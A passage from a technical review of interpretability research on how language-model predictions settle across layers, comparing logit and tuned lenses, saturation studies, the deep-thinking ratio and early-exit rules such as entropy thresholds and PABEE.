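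The unrestricted matrix leaves the length of a typical direction almost unchanged but shrinks a minority of directions by a factor of up to fifty. This agrees with the finding in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) that trained lenses need corrections in relatively few directions. Their low-rank lens uses over 95% fewer parameters and still matches the model's final output well.

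Kaplan concludes that the information is present at layer 12 but that the unembedding can't decode it there. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out that the matrix computes part of the prediction itself. He fitted its roughly 800,000 parameters to reproduce the full model's choices. A matrix that large could learn that certain features of the vector usually lead to a certain word, even if the model only makes that connection ten layers later.

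*Darkness Visible* reports that before any layer has run, the tuned lens ranks the correct next token first for 3.5% of tokens, against 0.7% for the logit lens. At that point the vector holds little more than the identity of the token just read, and the model hasn't yet computed anything from the context. The lens's trained map must therefore have learned which words tend to follow which.

A readout's score also depends on the text used to fit it. The readout Kaplan fitted to prose scored 0.663 on prose but only 0.165 on Python code, while a readout fitted to code scored 0.622 on the same code. Someone who measured settling layers with the prose readout might conclude that code settles much later than prose, when the low score came from not fitting the readout to code. A single readout fitted to prose, code and extracted facts together scored within about two points of each readout fitted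 to only one of them.

A more powerful readout doesn't necessarily recover much more information. When Kaplan added a small neural network to the matrix, tripling the number of parameters, acceptance on new text rose only from 0.638 to 0.645, while accuracy on the training text reached 0.954. The extra parameters had mostly memorized the training examples. He takes this as evidence that the limit is the information available at layer 12, though a larger readout might have recovered more with more training text.

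The opposite problem is a lens with too little training. A November 2025 revision of Belrose and colleagues' paper reportedly calls the released lenses severely undertrained, but that claim is unconfirmed. Belrose uploaded 9.59 gigabytes to *tuned-lens*, an online collection of lens files from EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, apparently in the same month, but gave no reason. If the claim is true, settling layers measured with the older files are probably too late, because a badly fitted lens misses predictions that a better one would find. Newer lenses could have the same problem, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained its own with all of the original settings. A researcher can check for this by training a lens for longer and seeing whether the settling layers change.

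Some readouts are not fitted to the final output. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, describes one that replaces the trained map with the network's average Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect the output. This readout may predict the next token less well than a tuned lens.

### Do the later layers still matter?

A prediction can settle while later layers still affect it. One layer might push towards "cat" and the next cancel it, or several layers together might be keeping "dog" the top prediction. To find out whether this is happening, a researcher has to change what the layers do and see whether the output changes.

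Belrose and colleagues ran causal tests on the tuned lens rather than on the later layers. To find the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output, they replaced the residual vector's value along each direction with its average over many texts. They then made the same replacements inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no directions that strongly affected the lens but not the model.

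This is good evidence that the lens relies only on features the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model has already finished using them. A lens that connects a feature with an answer at layer 18 would pass the test even if the model didn't make that connection until layer 22.

The researchers also tested the later layers of Pythia 6.9B by deleting each of its 32 layers in turn. Deleting the first layer did much damage, but deleting any other barely raised perplexity. The other 31 layers may still be necessary, because the remaining layers may make up for a missing one, and an average over millions of tokens can hide the few for which that layer was essential.

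In one GPT2-XL example from Lioubashevski and colleagues, the model predicts "artist" at two positions in the same text, but the prediction saturates at layer 25 in one and layer 40 in the other. When the researchers copied the vector from a saturation layer at one position into the computation at the other, the prediction saturated at the layer where they inserted it, and the final top token stayed the same. The copied vector was enough to keep the answer stable through the later layers. Those layers still ran, however, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have been skipped. The researchers also found that top tokens saturate in order in a network with random weights, so a stable top token needn't mean that a network has finished working something out.

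A more direct test would replace all the updates after the settling layer at once. Setting them to zero gives the logit lens, with the problems described above. A fairer choice is each layer's average update over many texts, which keeps whatever the layer always adds and removes what it computed for this particular text:

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[\,h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \overline{F}_k\Big]\,W_U .$$

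Here $\overline{F}_k$ is the average update of layer $k$. This is a tuned lens without the matrix, and its vector isn't fitted to the answer. If the top token stays the same when these averages replace the later layers' updates, the later layers weren't needed to choose it, and it can't have come from a trained map.

A change in the top token would be harder to interpret, because the later layers may have been still computing the answer or only converting a finished answer into the form that the unembedding reads. One could then run the feed-forward networks as usual and replace only the attention updates with their averages. If the original token returned, the prediction didn't require the later layers to gather more information from the context, though they might still have been processing the information they already had.

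Passing the test would show only that the later layers were unnecessary for choosing that token. Later tokens may still need the states from those layers, so anyone who wants to skip the layers would have to repeat the test as the model continues generating and compare the text that follows.

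## Which tokens settle early and which settle late?

A language model's top token often stops changing some layers before the end. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked for saturation events, their term for updates that move a token to the top, where it stays through the final layer. They ran 2,000 Wikipedia examples through a 24-layer GPT-2 and through WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and read each layer with the logit lens, without the normalization. They found 1,579 saturation events in GPT-2 and 1,184 in WikiLM, counting only feed-forward networks before the last layer.

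### How a token reaches first place

A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i .$$

The vectors $v_i$ are parameters of the model and stay the same for every input, while the weights $m_i$ depend on the input. If $e_w$ is the unembedding's vector for token $w$, adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream raises the token's score by $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$. Ignoring normalization, this multiplies the token's probability, relative to a token whose score doesn't change, by

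$$\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

Each vector therefore favours certain tokens wherever it is active. One of GPT-2's vectors favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

Geva and colleagues measured how much each of the ten vectors that contributed most to an update raised or lowered a given token's score. For GPT-2 tokens that reached first place and stayed there, the largest increase averaged 8.5, enough to multiply a relative probability by about 4,900. For tokens that fell from first place, the largest increase averaged 4.0, the largest decrease averaged 3.6, and the overall mean was close to zero. So a token usually loses first place because another token overtakes it, not because the network lowers its score. In the last few layers, however, some vectors do strongly lower the leading token's score.

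The most extreme changes came from under 2% of the vectors. Some of these, found at all depths, promote common tokens such as "the". Others, in the upper layers, promote unlikely tokens without changing the top of the ranking. Both kinds were active mostly when the input had at most three tokens or when the next token was easy to infer, like the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors may handle "easy" predictions. But a full stop is also one of the most common tokens in English, so this example can't show whether a prediction settles early because it is easy or because the token is frequent.

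The set of active vectors also helps show when WikiLM's prediction has settled. An exit rule based on it agreed with the full model 94.1% of the time and saved 3.2 of the 16 layers on average.

### First place, then second, then third

After the top token has settled, the remaining layers still change the tokens ranked below it. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the top places tend to settle in order, first before second and second before third. They used the logit lens on three trained models: GPT2-XL, the image classifier ViT-L/16, and the decoder of Whisper-large, which transcribes speech. On average, the order held for the top five places in GPT2-XL and ViT-L/16, but only for the top three in Whisper.

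To measure how consistent the order is, they compared every pair of places for each prediction. A pair counts as ordered only if the higher place settled at an earlier layer, so ties count against it. The coefficient is the share of ordered pairs minus the share of the rest:

| Model | Input | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 60,000 tokens of news text | 0.187 |
| ViT-L/16 | 5,000 small photographs | 0.149 |
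| Whisper-large | 5,000 speech recordings | 0.210 |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | Same amount of news text | 0.082 |

All four values are well above those from shuffled orders. But a value of 0.187 means that only about 59% of pairs are in order, so the tendency has many exceptions.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through separate tasks in order, choosing the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked, and so on. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a single layer's vector which of five tasks the model was on. For GPT2-XL, it was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Copying a vector from a saturation layer also makes the top token settle at once, as described earlier, but copying one from before that layer almost never does.

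The last row of the table is for a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Its top four places also tend to settle in order, and the classifier identifies the supposed task 86.1% of the time (against 33.3% by guessing). Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order is intrinsic to the transformer architecture. That may be right, but it makes the order weaker evidence that a trained model finishes determining the token for one place before it starts on the next.

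There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the tokens' scores roughly follow a bell curve. With many tokens, the highest scores tend to be further apart than those just below them, and the gap between first and second is on average about twice the gap between second and third. The token in second place can also move up or down, while the token in first place can only move down. If each update is small compared with the running total, first place will usually stop changing before the lower places do, whether or not the network has learned anything.

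*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers, whose weights are random, predict the same token for many different random inputs. The most frequent one appears 58.5 times as often as chance would suggest, so the top token may have little to do with the input.

In the trained model, early settling is some evidence that a prediction is good. When GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it kept changing until the last layer. Some of this difference could come from the contexts, since second choices may settle earlier where only a few words are plausible.

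### Frequent words first

Lioubashevski and colleagues start from the point where the top token settles. Gupta and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, look at the layers before that point. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs off at random points and had GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B predict the next token. They read every layer with the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released, so any doubts about how well those lenses were trained apply here too.

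Researchers sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up roughly a quarter of the text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the final layer. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were the top prediction for about 10% of the texts in early layers and for several times as many at the final layer.

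Later layers overturned most of the early predictions. When the first layer's top prediction in Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most frequent tokens, the final prediction was different about 80% of the time. When it was a token outside the hundred most frequent, the final prediction was different almost every time. The other models behaved similarly. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In the first layers, attention has brought in little information from the rest of the text, and without context a very common word is the best guess.

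They then grouped predictions by the kind of token the model finally chose, and recorded the first layer at which that token ranked top. These are approximate averages:

| Final token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | Layer 20 | Layer 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token long | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

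Prepositions and punctuation also came early. The table uses the first layer at which a token reaches its rank. The token can later lose that rank, but the researchers found the same overall pattern when they required it to stay there.

Function words can settle early even though later layers overturn most early predictions of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model continues 100 texts and its first layer ranks "the" first for 50 of them. The full model outputs "the" for 10 of those 50 and for none of the others. Every "the" in the final output has then been the top prediction since layer 1. But a system that stopped whenever layer 1 ranked "the" first would be wrong for 40 of the 50 texts.

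So an early settling layer can mean that the model's default prediction happened to be right. The later layers may still have been needed to rule out the alternatives, and nothing at layer 1 distinguishes the 10 texts from the 40. In the real models, the top token at layer 10 matched the final one almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. That could help an early-exit system, but the comparison still groups predictions by their final token, which a running system doesn't yet have at an early layer.

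### Later parts of a name

A token's position within an answer also matters. When Pythia-6.9B answered questions whose answers are three tokens long, like "New York City", the first token became its top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This is probably because there are few ways to continue once the model has written "New York".

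Frequency is unlikely to explain this drop. The tokens in these answers are mostly pieces of names, and there is no obvious reason why third pieces should be so much more common than first ones. However, the preceding text makes third pieces easier to predict than first ones.

The comparison between short and long answers is less clear. The first token of a longer answer settled later than a one-token answer, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to anticipate the rest of the name. But the two groups contain different facts, and the longer names might just be harder to recall. These figures also include only correct answers. When the researchers repeated the analysis on wrong answers, using another language model to mark where each one ended, the first token of a longer answer still needed more layers than the tokens after it, but longer answers didn't need more layers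 than one-token answers. Length alone therefore can't explain the extra depth.

### Finding the options, then choosing one

When a question has a fixed set of answers, the model can narrow its prediction to the valid options well before it settles on one. Gupta and colleagues gave models four worked examples followed by a question. The tasks included MMLU, where the answer is a letter from A to D, and classifying film reviews as "positive" or "negative". By about halfway through the network, the valid options had moved to the top of the ranking of possible next tokens, but their order continued to change in the second half.

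In Pythia-6.9B, some middle layers favoured "A" on the MMLU questions. For film reviews, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer, so reviews that the model finally labelled positive would appear to settle early, for much the same reason as "the" does in ordinary text.

An experiment that doesn't use a lens supports the division into two stages. The researchers copied the residual stream at the answer position of a film-review question into the same layer of an MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they did it in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". By that later layer, the vector already determined which kind of answer the model would give.

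For three of the models, the change came close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed valid options in all the top places. For Llama3-8B, the lens put the change too late, because invalid answers such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter stayed near the top. The model had apparently narrowed its predictions to the type of answer well before it met the strict criterion that valid options fill every top place.

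### Current open models

Most of these models are several years old. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured settling in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had only been pretrained, while the other five, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, had further training. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning or films, always choosing its most likely next token. Hu used the logit lens to read predictions at each layer and saturation as the criterion for settling.

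In every model except Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, compared with the 25% expected if tokens settled evenly across the layers. The share was 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the network. Most of the models had a minority of tokens that settled much earlier, which pulled the mean settling depth below the median.

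In the five models other than gpt-oss-20B, the layers above the average settling layer held 7% to 24% of the parameters, depending on the model and the subject of the prompt. Hu treats this share as an upper limit on what a perfect exit rule could skip on average. The potential savings were largest in Llama-3.1-8B.

These results aren't enough to conclude that further training makes tokens settle later, because Llama-3.1-8B, unlike the other models, fell into a loop. One of its runs of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones. A model that is repeating itself can copy the next token from the previous round, which is presumably easy. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B's tokens settled latest overall, even though 90% of the tokens it wrote on one prompt repeated ones from earlier in its output. A fairer comparison would have all six models read the same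 ordinary text.

The logit lens could also account for part of the difference, if it fails in more of gpt-oss-20B's layers than Llama-3.1-8B's. Hu didn't use a tuned lens, so the 33% and 85% figures describe these models as read through the logit lens.

Hu also found that the entropy of the intermediate predictions first rose, then fell around the middle of the network, before the top token was fixed. Together with the results of Lioubashevski and colleagues, this suggests that the model first narrows its predictions to a few candidates, then fixes the top one, and then those below it. A prediction can therefore be fairly concentrated while its top token is still likely to change.

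### Easy, frequent or favoured by the lens?

The claim that early layers guess frequent words depends heavily on the choice of lens. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers instead. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. That is plausible, because nearly the whole vocabulary is rare, so a lens that produces nearly arbitrary tokens will mostly produce rare ones.

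The tuned lens could have the opposite problem. If a layer's vector contains little information about the context, the lens best matches the final output by predicting common words. Its fitted offset alone could produce that prediction, even if nothing in the vector favoured those words, and the "guess" would then come from the lens rather than the model.

Gupta and colleagues offer three arguments that the tuned lens isn't biased towards common words, but two of them are unconvincing. The first is that the average probability the lens gives each token is close to the average at the final layer. Training rewards this match, so one would expect it whether or not the lens is biased. The second is that a biased lens should favour common words at every layer, and the tuned lens does so only in early ones. But a biased lens would also default to common words less as the vectors came to contain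 more information.

Their third argument, an experiment, is better evidence. They trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" counted towards the training loss a thousand times less often. "The" remained the second most common top prediction in the early layers, so the preference for it doesn't depend on the lens being trained on it so often. However, the lens was still trained on all the other common words, and an offset that raises those might also raise "the" if their unembedding vectors are similar.

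Part of the preference for frequent words may come from the model's final stage, which every lens uses. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that a bias term in this stage shifts predictions towards the frequencies of words in the training text. The logit lens results show that this shift isn't enough to put common words on top in early layers, but it means that the preference needn't come from the layer being read.

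Under either explanation, predictions of frequent words at layer 1 show that a simple map can't yet extract much of the context, not that some words are easy to predict. The later tokens of names are better evidence that easy content settles early, because they are predictable from context without being especially common.

Function words may settle early largely because they are common and often easy to predict. Separating the effects of frequency and predictability would require using both lenses to compare tokens that have the same final probability in the model but differ in frequency. When researchers compare words of equal surprisal, function words can resolve late, as the chapter on human reading describes.

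## Does late settling show that a model is reasoning harder?

If predictable words tend to settle early, a prediction that settles late might have taken more work. Chen and colleagues propose measuring a reasoning model's effort by how late its predictions settle instead of by how much it writes. In a summary for general readers, they compare the layers to the floors of a building. The prediction for an easy word settles on the ground floor, while that for a difficult word keeps changing on the way up.

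### The deep-thinking ratio

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that count as deep-thinking, meaning that they settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers. For $T$ tokens and $L$ layers, it is

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{\,t : c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil\,\}.$$

Chen and colleagues use the logit lens and define $c_t$ as the first layer where the Jensen–Shannon divergence crosses a threshold of 0.5, so $c_t$ can miss revisions in later layers.

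When GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, answered one science question, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers. The final answer and the tokens after "+" and "=" settled late. The number "13" settled earlier once it had appeared. Predictability could explain this pattern just as well as the idea that late tokens take more work. Many numbers can follow an equals sign, and a model can copy a number it has already written.

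### Five groups of responses

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on eight model variants. Six were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times.

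For each combination of model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses by their ratio, divided them into five groups and correlated the ratio with average accuracy across the groups. They did the same for response length and several measures of confidence. One of these, self-certainty, measures how far the model's final distributions are from giving every token the same probability.

| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy |
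|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Log probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The correlation for the deep-thinking ratio was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a correlation of −0.657 on that test but 0.855 on AIME 2025. GPT-OSS-20B at the medium reasoning level had −0.192 on AIME 2024 and only 0.161 on AIME 2025.

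Each of these correlations is calculated from five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual responses. If accuracy in the five groups were 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 78%, the correlation across the groups would be 1, but the correlation between a response's group number and whether it is correct would be only 0.06. A correlation based on five points is also imprecise. Two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.69, positive or negative, about one time in five. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for 30 positive results out of 32, even though many of them share a model or a set of questions. The relationship is probably real, but 0.687 does not measure how well the ratio predicts whether a single response is correct.

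Two of the confidence measures show how fragile the method can be. Log probability and negative perplexity rank responses in the same order, because each is a function of the other, so they should produce the same five groups. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level on AIME 2025, log probability has a correlation of 0.616 with accuracy, while negative perplexity has one of −0.677. Perplexity enlarges differences among the least confident responses, so one extreme group can presumably determine the correlation.

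The correlation also depends on the measure of divergence. For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level on AIME 2025, it was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.633 with cosine distance and −0.698 with the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence is numerically unstable here. But they also used a threshold of 0.5 for all three measures, even though their scales differ.

### Is the ratio mostly measuring length?

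The ratio is a share of tokens, so it falls whenever a model adds text that settles early. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a wrong response to an AIME geometry problem has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while a correct response to the same problem has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. If each of these tokens reflects extra effort, the model put over five times as much extra effort into the wrong answer. A higher ratio may only mean that a response contains less repetition and fewer routine phrases.

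The shortness of a response predicts accuracy nearly as well as the deep-thinking ratio does, and it had the stronger correlation in 12 of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark. The ratio has a higher average correlation only because of one variant, GPT-OSS-120B at the low level, whose longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Across the other seven variants, the mean correlation is 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the ratio.

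Chen and colleagues object that using shortness as a predictor is a post hoc adjustment. Their objection is fair, since one must know beforehand that a model's long responses tend to be worse. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that whether they are worse depends on the model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% for medium-length responses and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% for the longest tenth, only a few points below its peak.

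A better test would compare responses of similar length to the same question, because controlling for length can reverse a correlation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) correlated the difficulty of programming problems with how directly a model's internal state moves as it writes. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was −0.741 before controlling for length and +0.479 afterwards.

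Comparing responses to the same question would also remove differences in difficulty. The five groups apparently mix responses to all the questions in a benchmark. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so if hard questions also produce lower ratios, difficulty could explain some of the correlation. It would be odd for a measure of effort to be lower on hard questions.

GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate at its high reasoning level than at its low one, but its deep-thinking ratio is lower at the high level. Chen and colleagues suggest that at the high level the model spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less revision in the late layers for each. They caution that the ratio might not be comparable across models or reasoning levels.

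### Choosing responses after 50 tokens

The ratio could still be useful even if it doesn't measure effort. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many responses and take the most frequent answer. Think@n, which Chen and colleagues built on the ratio, starts 48 responses and computes the ratio over the first 50 tokens of each. It stops the 24 with the lowest ratios, lets the rest finish, and takes their most frequent answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a version that selects by self-certainty for comparison.

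| Model and benchmark | All 48 vote | Best half by self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
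| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote every time and used 48% to 50% fewer tokens. The reduction comes from abandoning half the responses almost immediately, so any rule that does this, including picking 24 at random, would reduce token use by about as much. The main comparison doesn't include a random half, so it's hard to tell how much the ratio contributes to accuracy.

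The gains are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's gain of two points is less than one problem. Chen and colleagues also report two scores for the full vote on this benchmark at the same token count, 92.7% in one experiment and 90.0% in another, and that difference is larger than the gain.

Fifty tokens are less than 1% of an average GPT-OSS-120B response on AIME 2025, and in the geometry example the model has barely begun to restate the problem by then. Yet selecting responses by the ratio over their first 50 tokens gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the first 2,000 tokens and 94.0% for the whole response. If the ratio measured the effort of solving the problem, a longer sample would be expected to work better. The ratio over the first 50 tokens may instead reflect how a response opens, which could be useful for selection for other reasons.

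### Late tokens and relevant tokens

Effort would be a more convincing explanation if the tokens that settle late were the ones that mattered for the answer. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) tested this in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, using three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They gave each model 200 problems each in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. They counted a token as relevant to the answer if its final-layer vector had an unusually strong statistical dependence on the vector for the correct answer.

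In the ten combinations of model and area with enough data, between 63% and 94% of the relevant tokens settled late, with an average of 82%. Yauw and colleagues call this decisive evidence that relevant tokens are a subset of late ones, but between 46% and 76% of all tokens settled late, so much of the overlap would occur even if relevance and depth were unrelated. The 82% average is above that range, which suggests some connection, though the 63% for the Llama model on code may not be above chance.

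At most about a tenth of the tokens that settled late were relevant, so late settling is weak evidence that a token is relevant. The set of relevant tokens also varied between responses. When a model solved the same mathematics problem three times, on average only 9% to 28% of the tokens marked as relevant in at least one response were marked in all three.

Yauw and colleagues used the same thresholds as Chen and colleagues but required the divergence to stay low through all later layers. They also applied the model's final normalization, which Chen and colleagues' formula omits. These differences, or the choice of models, could explain why they found so many more late tokens than the 14% and 19% in the geometry example. They didn't test the main result, that the ratio predicts accuracy across responses.

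The late tokens were mostly spacing, punctuation and function words such as "the", while the relevant ones included "So", "Wait", "First" and "Total". This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' example, in which function words often settled early, but commas are so frequent that they could dominate a list of late tokens even if they settled late less often than numbers do. The share of each type of token that settles late would be a more useful figure.

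Without such figures, the ratio could reflect the mix of tokens in a response. If symbols tend to settle late, a response with more equations and less prose will have a higher ratio, even if the model computes each symbol in the usual way. Some tokens may also count as deep-thinking only because the logit lens fails to detect the model's prediction in earlier layers. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens, and comparing tokens of the same type and surprisal, would help separate these explanations.

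### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, approached the question by intervening in the model. They skipped one layer for all tokens up to a certain position, then measured how much this changed the computation for the tokens after it. The size of the change gives the layer's importance $e_\ell$, and the depth score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

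$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The depth score stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that required linking more facts. If harder problems depended more on late layers, their score would be higher, but with only 20 examples per level, a small difference would be easy to miss.

Skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later tokens but did affect the prediction of the current one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current token's probabilities. If so, a prediction can settle late without a reasoning step that later tokens build on. But the depth score leaves out work that affects only the current token, so it could stay flat as problems get harder even if the model revises its predictions more in late layers.

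In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used the logit lens and other measures to compare a sentence-completion task, school-level word problems and AIME 2024. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the divergence from the final prediction fell below half its maximum at layers 60, 57 and 59 respectively. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no consistent increase over the models they were built from. However, the measure can be erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three tasks. Both studies also average over many tokens, which could hide the effect of a few difficult ones.

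In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by studying a single token. They gave models short family stories ending in a phrase like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" and had them supply the relationship. A longer chain of links between the two people made the task harder. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and were also poor at the task.

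Curth and colleagues also copied internal states between versions of a story to trace when the model moved information from one token to another. With longer chains, the model generally began moving information in earlier layers. A model can therefore use more layers on a harder problem by starting sooner, and measuring when the prediction settles wouldn't detect this. After training on the task, how the model used its layers depended more clearly on difficulty, especially when the researchers didn't try to preserve its general language ability.

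A reasoning model can also handle a harder problem by writing more steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) grouped MATH problems by their number of equations. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered without written steps, its accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With written steps, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. The model tended to write more tokens for problems with more equations, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Each written step can be fairly simple even when the whole problem is hard, so a harder problem needn't make individual tokens settle later.

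## How does a model decide while running that it can stop?

An exit rule has to estimate whether the remaining layers would change the prediction, because the model hasn't run them yet. It uses signals that are already available, such as how confident the current prediction is or whether the last few layers agreed on it.

### Confidence in the current prediction

The simplest rules look at one layer at a time. Let $p_\ell(v)$ be the probability that the exit at layer $\ell$ gives to a label or token $v$, and let $p_\ell^{(1)}$ and $p_\ell^{(2)}$ be the two highest probabilities. The model stops at the first layer where

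$$p_\ell^{(1)} \ge \lambda, \qquad p_\ell^{(1)} - p_\ell^{(2)} \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\log p_\ell(v) < S,$$

depending on whether the rule uses the top probability, the margin or the entropy. With only two labels, the three rules are equivalent. A top probability of 0.9 always means a margin of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Top probability, entropy and margin can disagree when the vocabulary is large. Suppose one prediction gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives one token 0.55 and 45 others 0.01 each. The first has the higher top probability and much lower entropy (0.97 bits against 3.46). But the second has the larger margin (0.54 against 0.20), so a later layer could not as easily move another token ahead of its top one. *TIDE* also describes entropy as unreliable for generated text, where it is naturally high.

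DeeBERT, the version of BERT with a classifier after each layer, uses the entropy rule. A higher threshold $S$ makes it faster but less accurate. Xin and colleagues used development data to choose values of $S$ for each dataset, then measured quality on separate test data. Few inputs exited at layers, such as layer 11 of BERT-base, whose classifiers were no better than earlier ones.

But low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, studied ALBERT, a 12-layer relative of BERT that shares weights between layers. When the model judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, the entropy of its predictions kept falling with depth, but its error rate rose after layer 10.

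### Agreement between layers

Zhou and colleagues' alternative, PABEE, ignores probabilities and waits for the predicted label to stop changing. A counter starts at zero and follows

$$c_\ell = \begin{cases} c_{\ell-1} + 1 & \text{if layers } \ell \text{ and } \ell-1 \text{ predict the same label,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model stops when the counter reaches a chosen number $t$, called the patience. In the following invented example, a six-layer model judges whether a film review is positive.

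| Layer | Probability of "positive" | Label | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | negative | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | positive | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | negative | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | negative | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | negative | 2 |
| 6 | 0.10 | negative | 3 |

A rule that stops once the top probability reaches 0.9 returns "positive" after layer 2. With a patience of 2, the model stops after layer 5 and returns "negative", as the full model would. But patience also sets a minimum depth. Zhou and colleagues used a patience of 6 for their main results, which requires seven layers in a row to agree, so a 12-layer model can never skip more than five layers, however easy the input.

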